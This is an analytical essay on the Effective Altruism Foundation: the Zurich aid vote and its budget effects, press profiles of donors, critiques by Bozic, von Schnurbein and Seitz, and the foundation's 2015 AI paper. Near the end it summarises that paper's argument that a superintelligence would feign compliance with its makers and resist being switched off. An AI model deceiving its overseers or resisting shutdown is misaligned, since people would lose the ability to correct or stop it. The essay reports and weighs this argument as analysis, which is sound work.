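The NZZ supplied four of the six items on the campaign, including the only two with pointed headlines. "Zürich spielt wieder einmal Weltretterin" (Zurich plays saviour of the world yet again) is mocking and almost certainly heads a commentary. "Zürich kann die Welt nicht alleine retten" (Zurich cannot save the world alone) quotes someone the headline does not name. The speaker could have been an opponent giving a reason to vote No, or a supporter, since Zurlinden wanted other cities and the federal government to follow. Another NZZ item was about the generosity of the Goldküste, the wealthy shore of Lake Zurich, and is probably the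 analysis that Metzler used. SRF asked "Wie viel Geld soll die Stadt ausgeben?" (How much money should the city spend?), a sensible question about a proposal that set a range.

The remaining NZZ headline from the campaign, "Effektiver Altruismus: Stadt Zürich soll globale Armut bekämpfen" (Effective altruism: city of Zurich should fight global poverty), is the only one of the 21 to mention effective altruism. None mentions EAF. EAF had hoped to make its ideas better known, but its proposal got much more publicity than the organisation did.

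Metzler's article is the best evidence for Vollmer's view, but it is missing from his list. It opens teasingly, but it has a friendly headline, quotes two supporters at length and gives the opponents one short paragraph. Its absence suggests that Vollmer compiled the list hastily rather than picking out the flattering pieces. He also left out some sceptical-sounding material, such as an NZZ piece of 29 August 2019 that the DEAR Foundation records under the title "Old development aid is not a future model", though the title does not show whether the piece dealt with the Zurich vote.

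### The money after the vote

Before the vote Daniel Leupi, the Green politician in charge of the city's finances, announced that if voters said Yes he would budget 8 million francs a year for aid, a little under half a tax percentage point. Vollmer compares this with the usual 3 million and concludes that EAF's initiative had more than doubled the budget. But the city was already going to spend about 5 million in 2019, as Metzler reported, and the increase over that figure is 60 percent. The legal minimum of 0.3 points was also worth about 5 million, so the new law required Zurich to spend roughly what it was already spending. The rest of the increase depended on Leupi and his successors.

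Vollmer estimated that the initiative cost about $220,000, mostly in senior staff time, and that the additional money was worth $20–160 million at present value. He assumed that the budget would rise by about $5 million a year, subtracted a fifth for years in which the city would invoke the deficit rule, and counted about fifty years of payments, discounted at 2 to 12 percent. This comes to $80–1,100 raised for every dollar spent. Adjusting for the likelihood that Zurich would spend the money less well than GiveWell's favourite charities reduced the range to between $1.40 and $50. At the low end, the initiative did no better than ordinary fundraising. A starting budget of 5 million francs instead of 3 million would lower all these ranges by about two fifths.

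The choice of projects therefore mattered as much as the size of the budget. Vollmer expected much of the money to go to large local charities, and perhaps some to TamTam, a Swiss group that mainly raises money for malaria nets. EAF had the contacts to push for a strict reading of the effectiveness clause, but it had moved on to other work, so he asked for volunteers to take over. Leupi's 8 million was only a plan, and it doesn't show what the city later paid or how far research guided the grants.

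The federal government did not follow Zurich's example, although Vollmer had thought the clear result might make cuts in national aid less likely. Pomeranz has continued to make the case in the press, most recently with fellow economist Kistler. In *Swiss public backs development aid even as politicians cut budgets*, they write that Swiss aid fell from 0.45 percent of national income in 2021 to 0.36 percent in 2025, and that parliament approved further cuts that December, although only 14 percent of voters wanted them.

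## How did the foundation's people present their ideas, and what did critics say?

Noémie Zurlinden talked to the press about her own giving more than a year before Zurich voted on aid. *Effektive Altruisten* (Leuenberger 2018), published in Migros-Magazin, profiled her along with Meret Schneider of Sentience Politics and Jonas Müller, a software developer who donated to EAF. The article, which the University of Basel still hosts, is sympathetic, and the three explain themselves at length in it. By contrast, Ivo Bozic's autumn 2016 article in Jungle World portrayed EAF's president, Adriano Mannino, as something close to a swindler.

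### Three donors in Migros-Magazin

Zurlinden, then 27, gave about 10 percent of her income. She threw printed appeals straight into the waste paper and consulted GiveWell before choosing a charity. The year before, she had given to GiveDirectly, which makes direct payments to people in need in Kenya, and she occasionally gave to Sentience Politics.

Müller, 31, gave far more, between 55 and 60 percent of his salary. He had worked for a media-freedom organisation in Sweden and then read a book by Peter Singer. When his contract ended, he took a well-paid job in Switzerland so that he could donate more, a strategy effective altruists call "earning to give". He told Leuenberger that he had never aimed for a particular percentage and gave what remained after a modest life with holidays, ice cream and the occasional special beer.

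Schneider, 25, fits the label least well. She gave about 200 francs a month to whatever seemed most urgent, such as an animal sanctuary or a Greenpeace campaign, and admitted that this was not strict effective altruism. Her main contribution was her work running Sentience Politics on a very low salary, although she thought she could have earned more as a stock-exchange trader.

The three also answered some common criticisms. Müller denied that logical thinking makes people cold. He said that everyone helps somebody and that he did not limit his help to people close to him. Two years earlier, in *Spende gut, alles gut*, an interview for the broadcaster SRF, Bleisch (2016) had asked the economist Dina Pomeranz whether thinking about efficiency destroys part of the idea of helping. Pomeranz answered more sharply than Müller, saying that patients want the most effective medicine from their doctor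 and that nobody would suggest limiting medical care to pity and comforting words.

Leuenberger mentions radicals who argue that it is more rational to let severely disabled people die if they wish to, because the money spent on their treatment could help many others. Schneider thought this argument had no direct connection with effective altruism, and Zurlinden said it had none at all. Neither explained where the reasoning goes wrong, though someone who considers only the cost per person helped could well reach the same conclusion.

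Critics also say that charities treat only the symptoms of poverty. Müller countered that deworming keeps children in school and so makes society more stable in the long run. But Georg von Schnurbein, who directs the Center for Philanthropy Studies at the University of Basel, later pointed out that the evidence for this is disputed. A celebrated 2004 study found large benefits for health and schooling, but in a region where worms were unusually common and aggressive, and later studies confirmed these benefits only partly or not at all (von Schnurbein, 2021, *Effektiver Altruismus als philosophische Ethik und soziale Bewegung*). Pomeranz had answered the same objection with malaria nets, which she credited with saving four million lives between 2000 and 2015. She thought it would be cynical to refuse someone a net because fighting tax evasion matters more. Her answer is better than Müller's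 because it doesn't depend on the nets also changing society.

The article contains nothing about AI. Future beings appear only in a box of principles, one of which is to give present and future sentient beings as good a life as possible. Müller said he donated to EAF so that it could spread its ideas, and readers probably imagined talks about charity. By then EAF's priority was research on future suffering, so his money may have funded that research.

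### Mannino's price for a life

Bozic describes a talk Mannino gave at a vegan summer festival on Berlin's Alexanderplatz. He compares Mannino to a man selling electric blankets on a "Kaffeefahrt", a cheap coach outing where salesmen pressure pensioners into buying overpriced goods.

Bozic attributes two versions of the same calculation to Mannino. In the first, anyone who eats vegan for a year saves 200 lives, while anyone who donates $100 a month for a year saves over 10,000, at less than 12 cents per life. In the second, $1,000 saves 10,000 lives, or 10 cents each. Bozic is a hostile source, but he probably did not invent the figure of 10,000, because the Parmenides Foundation's profile page, *Adriano Mannino*, lists a talk at ETH Zurich on how to save 10,000 lives with scientific thinking.

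The lives must be those of animals, since even EAF's supporters put the cost of saving a child at 2,800 francs. Most must be small animals such as chickens and fish, because hardly anyone eats 200 larger ones in a year. "Save" is also a loose word here, because farmers breed fewer animals when people buy less meat, so the typical animal "saved" never exists. Someone who cares mainly about suffering can count that as a success, but few listeners would understand it as saving a life.

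The donation was supposed to pay for flyers and other publicity that would persuade people to become vegan. If one vegan year saves 200 animals, saving 10,000 takes 50 vegan years, all of which the $1,200 has to bring about and none of which would have happened otherwise. If a flyer costs 20 cents to print and hand out, the money pays for 6,000 flyers, and ten of the people who take one would have to become vegan and stay vegan for five years. If they gave up after six months, the cost would be $1.20 per animal, ten times as high. The calculation also depends on how far production falls when some people stop buying meat, because lower prices may lead others to eat more.

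Researchers could test the persuasive effect with a randomised trial, and EAF was asking Zurich that same year to look for this kind of evidence in aid projects. Bozic does not mention a trial supporting Mannino's figure or say that he asked for one.

If saving a life takes 12 cents, a year of vegan eating does no more good than a $24 donation, which is awkward for vegans. Mannino seems to have accepted a similar conclusion, since he told his audience that people overrate the importance of their own consumption.

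### Votes instead of shopping

His other reason was political. He argued that making society vegan through shopping would require convincing 100 percent of consumers, whereas in a democracy a 51 percent majority can pass laws that apply to everyone.

Laws do bind people who would never change voluntarily, and voters may support rules they do not follow when they shop. Bozic puts the share of vegans in Germany at one percent, yet a third of Basel's voters supported a daily vegan menu in public canteens in 2018. But Mannino's comparison omits the fact that a third of the vote changes no law, while a consumer campaign achieves something each time one person eats less meat.

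It also fits badly with his arithmetic. The 12 cents make sense as the cost of turning individuals vegan, the method he was telling people not to rely on. If the money was meant to win votes instead, he needed to estimate how likely a campaign was to succeed and how many animals the resulting law would spare.

Bozic does not make this objection. His best point is that Mannino was asking for donations to his own organisation on the basis of a calculation he presented himself, which should make an audience wary. The same concern applies to Müller's gifts to EAF, though Leuenberger did not raise it. An organisation that persuades others to give may raise more money than it costs to run, but donors usually have to rely on its own account of its influence.

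Bozic's other argument is weaker. He notes that the Kreuzberg petition needed only a few thousand signatures, not 51 percent, implying that a small minority was imposing its diet on the district. But signatures only get a proposal considered, not adopted.

The rest of Bozic's column is ridicule. He calls Mannino's philosophy "billiges Blendwerk" (cheap trickery), describes the audience nodding along between the vegan snack stalls, and identifies Singer only as an advocate of euthanasia. He reports that Mannino promised to make "first Berlin, then Germany and then the whole world" vegan. Bozic insists that the quotation is verbatim, presumably because German readers will think of a Nazi marching song with a similar progression. Mannino may have been joking. The column is funny in places. A listener might well distrust such round numbers, but Bozic never explains which of them is wrong.

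### A dispute in a bank's magazine

Von Schnurbein appears briefly in Leuenberger's article, explaining that most donors are satisfied with the "warm glow" of giving. He was much more critical in early 2019. *Gegensätze* (2019), an issue of the Swiss bank Vontobel's client magazine, contains interviews with him and with Stefan Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich who had pledged to give away 10 percent of his income. Neither spoke for EAF, and their disagreement was about the whole movement. The editors called both men ethicists, although von Schnurbein studied business administration and is a professor of foundation management. They answered separate questions, so neither had to reply to the other.

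Von Schnurbein conceded that there was certainly nothing wrong with the movement getting more people to donate. But he considered effective altruism very dangerous as a solution to the world's problems, because its supporters sometimes apply purely theoretical ethics directly to practice. He complained that they rely on averages, from which one can learn nothing about any individual, and on randomised trials, which are not always as precise as they seem.

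The complaint about averages is weak, because a donor choosing between two programmes wants to know which helps more people on average. The complaint about precision is stronger. The deworming studies show that researchers can measure a programme's effect correctly in one district and still mislead donors about its effect in the next.

His strongest example was someone who earns a high salary at a tobacco company and gives the money away. That person counts as an effective altruist, he said, even though the overall effect of their life may be bad. Supporters of earning to give usually reply that somebody else would otherwise take the job and donate less, an argument von Schnurbein himself described in 2021. But this argument would excuse almost any job, so it matters whether effective altruists recognise any moral limits on doing good.

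Riedener said it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save two others, and wrong to force help on people who do not want it. He also allowed that a personal relationship can be a reason to rescue a friend before a stranger, but he gave such ties limited weight. If the same resources could save a hundred lives in developing countries, he thought effectiveness mattered more. He therefore distinguished effective altruism from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being overall. Schneider and Zurlinden could have used this distinction, since a person can compare charities by cost and still hold that nobody may abandon a patient to save money. Riedener did not discuss tobacco, and it is less clear whether taking a harmful job violates anyone's rights.

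Von Schnurbein also called the movement elitist. He said that it denies that donors know what is good, and that he had never heard of a tradesman joining. Riedener's interview gives some support to the claim about donors. Riedener recommended funds run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, where donors no longer decide exactly where their money goes, and said this was much more effective. Von Schnurbein later wrote of an "altruistic dictator" who decides for everyone which programmes deserve support. That is exaggerated, since nobody has to use the funds and Schneider openly followed her own judgement. The lack of tradesmen is a reason to doubt the movement's recruitment, but not its advice about nets.

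### Critics who named EAF

In his 2021 article in the journal Soziale Arbeit, von Schnurbein repeated many of these criticisms and named EAF. He took the Zurich result as a sign of how persuasive effective altruism can be, though he wrongly wrote that voters had accepted the foundation's initiative, when they had accepted the counterproposal. He also thought that simple formulas that hide complicated calculations and many assumptions easily achieve such success.

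The article's most serious charge is that effective altruists offer no systemic solutions. Von Schnurbein argued that nets and deworming tablets alone will not end poverty, because poor countries also need stronger institutions, political participation and human rights. Returning to Singer's drowning child, he said that pulling the boy out of the pond is not enough and that somebody has to take the time to teach him to swim. Pomeranz's 2016 answer, that one can do both, still applies. She added that healthy and educated people are better able to improve their own institutions.

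Von Schnurbein thought the movement preferred projects with quick, measurable results. This criticism fits GiveWell better than EAF, which had tried to change a city's law and whose animal project had tried to change a constitution. EAF's research on future suffering is open to the opposite objection, that nobody can measure whether it works.

By then, he was less worried about the movement's power. He cited an estimate that people in Germany gave about 11.3 million euros a year by effective altruist criteria, roughly 0.1 percent of all donations there.

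Karolin Seitz's English-language briefing *What you get for your dollar* (2019) had already listed EAF among the movement's organisations and criticised the movement from a human-rights perspective. She argued that charity depends on the rich continuing to accumulate wealth, and that they may have little interest in changing the system that made them rich. She also described effective altruists as avoiding governments and funding programmes directly. This did not fit EAF well, because it was then waiting for Zurich's parliament to vote on a public aid budget.

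### Future suffering and the AI paper

Riedener told Vontobel's clients that effective altruists were paying increasing attention to the distant future. He listed AI, natural disasters, disease and nuclear war as possible causes of human extinction, which he called an astronomically large loss. In a later interview with Gull and Nickl in *Doing Good Effectively*, he said that doing good includes allowing future generations to be born. EAF's researchers worried more about future suffering than about extinction, so his remarks did not reflect the foundation's priorities. *Der Effektive Altruismus*, a flyer for the German-speaking public, was a little closer to those priorities. It aimed for a "suffering-free, fulfilled life" for all sentient beings, but put freedom from suffering and fulfilment side by side.

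The foundation's own case about AI was available in German from 12 November 2015, in the discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015). The Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the co-authors. The paper begins with familiar problems, such as an unforeseen interaction between trading algorithms in 2010, when some major shares lost more than 90 percent of their value within minutes before recovering. The paper also cites a forecast that 47 percent of American jobs would very probably be automatable within 10 to 20 years, and suggests examining a basic income.

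The foundation's people argued against the idea that humans could always switch off a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field. Such a system could have almost any final goal, but staying in operation and acquiring resources would help it achieve nearly all of them. If it saw a risk of being switched off, it would therefore behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to reduce that risk. Much of this follows from the definition, because a superintelligence that failed to foresee being switched off would not be very intelligent. The foundation's people reported that many experts considered superintelligence plausible within the century, but the argument itself does not establish that anyone will build one.

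The paper's most distinctive part is about machines that might suffer. Metzinger's conditions for suffering are that a system is conscious, has a model of itself, can represent its frustrated preferences within that model, and cannot help experiencing the model's contents as real. The paper says it is at least conceivable that many sufficiently complex computers would meet these conditions. People might then create such beings in huge numbers, mistake them for unconscious objects and use them as disposable research tools. In the worst case the number of victims would be astronomical, an idea that Althaus and Gloor developed in their essay on s-risks the following year.

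Several of the proposals resemble EAF's animal campaigns. Ethics committees would supervise research on brain-like computers, as they do experiments on animals. Researchers would avoid or delay creating artificial beings that can suffer, partly because nobody would represent those beings politically. The authors rejected a ban on risky AI research, which they expected to drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. They preferred international cooperation modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

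The paper argues that expensive precautions are worthwhile even against unlikely dangers if enough is at stake. As with Mannino's flyers, the argument depends heavily on multiplying a small chance by a very large number. Researchers could in principle count how many people a flyer turns vegan, but they have no comparable way to measure the probability of mass suffering among machines. The argument requires only that this probability be more than infinitesimal, and many other speculative dangers could meet that condition.

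Eight professors endorsed the paper's main points, among them Malte Helmert, who taught AI in Basel, and Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich. Their support made it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but they did not necessarily all accept the passages on machine suffering. The English version followed in December 2015. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now carries a notice that it is out of date and may not represent the foundation's current views.

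The online magazine Telepolis published the argument about the plug under a headline that translates as "Anyone who thinks we can simply pull the plug in an emergency is wrong". The Parmenides Foundation page lists the piece without a date, among other undated media items. Some of these have headlines about giving or meat, such as "Wie Gutes tun?" (How to do good?) in the NZZ and "Unsere Doppelmoral des Fleischessens" (Our double standard on eating meat) from Deutschlandfunk. SRF's business programme ECO ran "Geld verdienen, um es zu verschenken" (Earning money to give it away), apparently in September 2015. Mannino wrote about humanitarian intervention in nature for an academic journal that year. The headlines listed for him from the FAZ and the Süddeutsche Zeitung are about the pandemic, including who should get scarce vaccines and treatment first.
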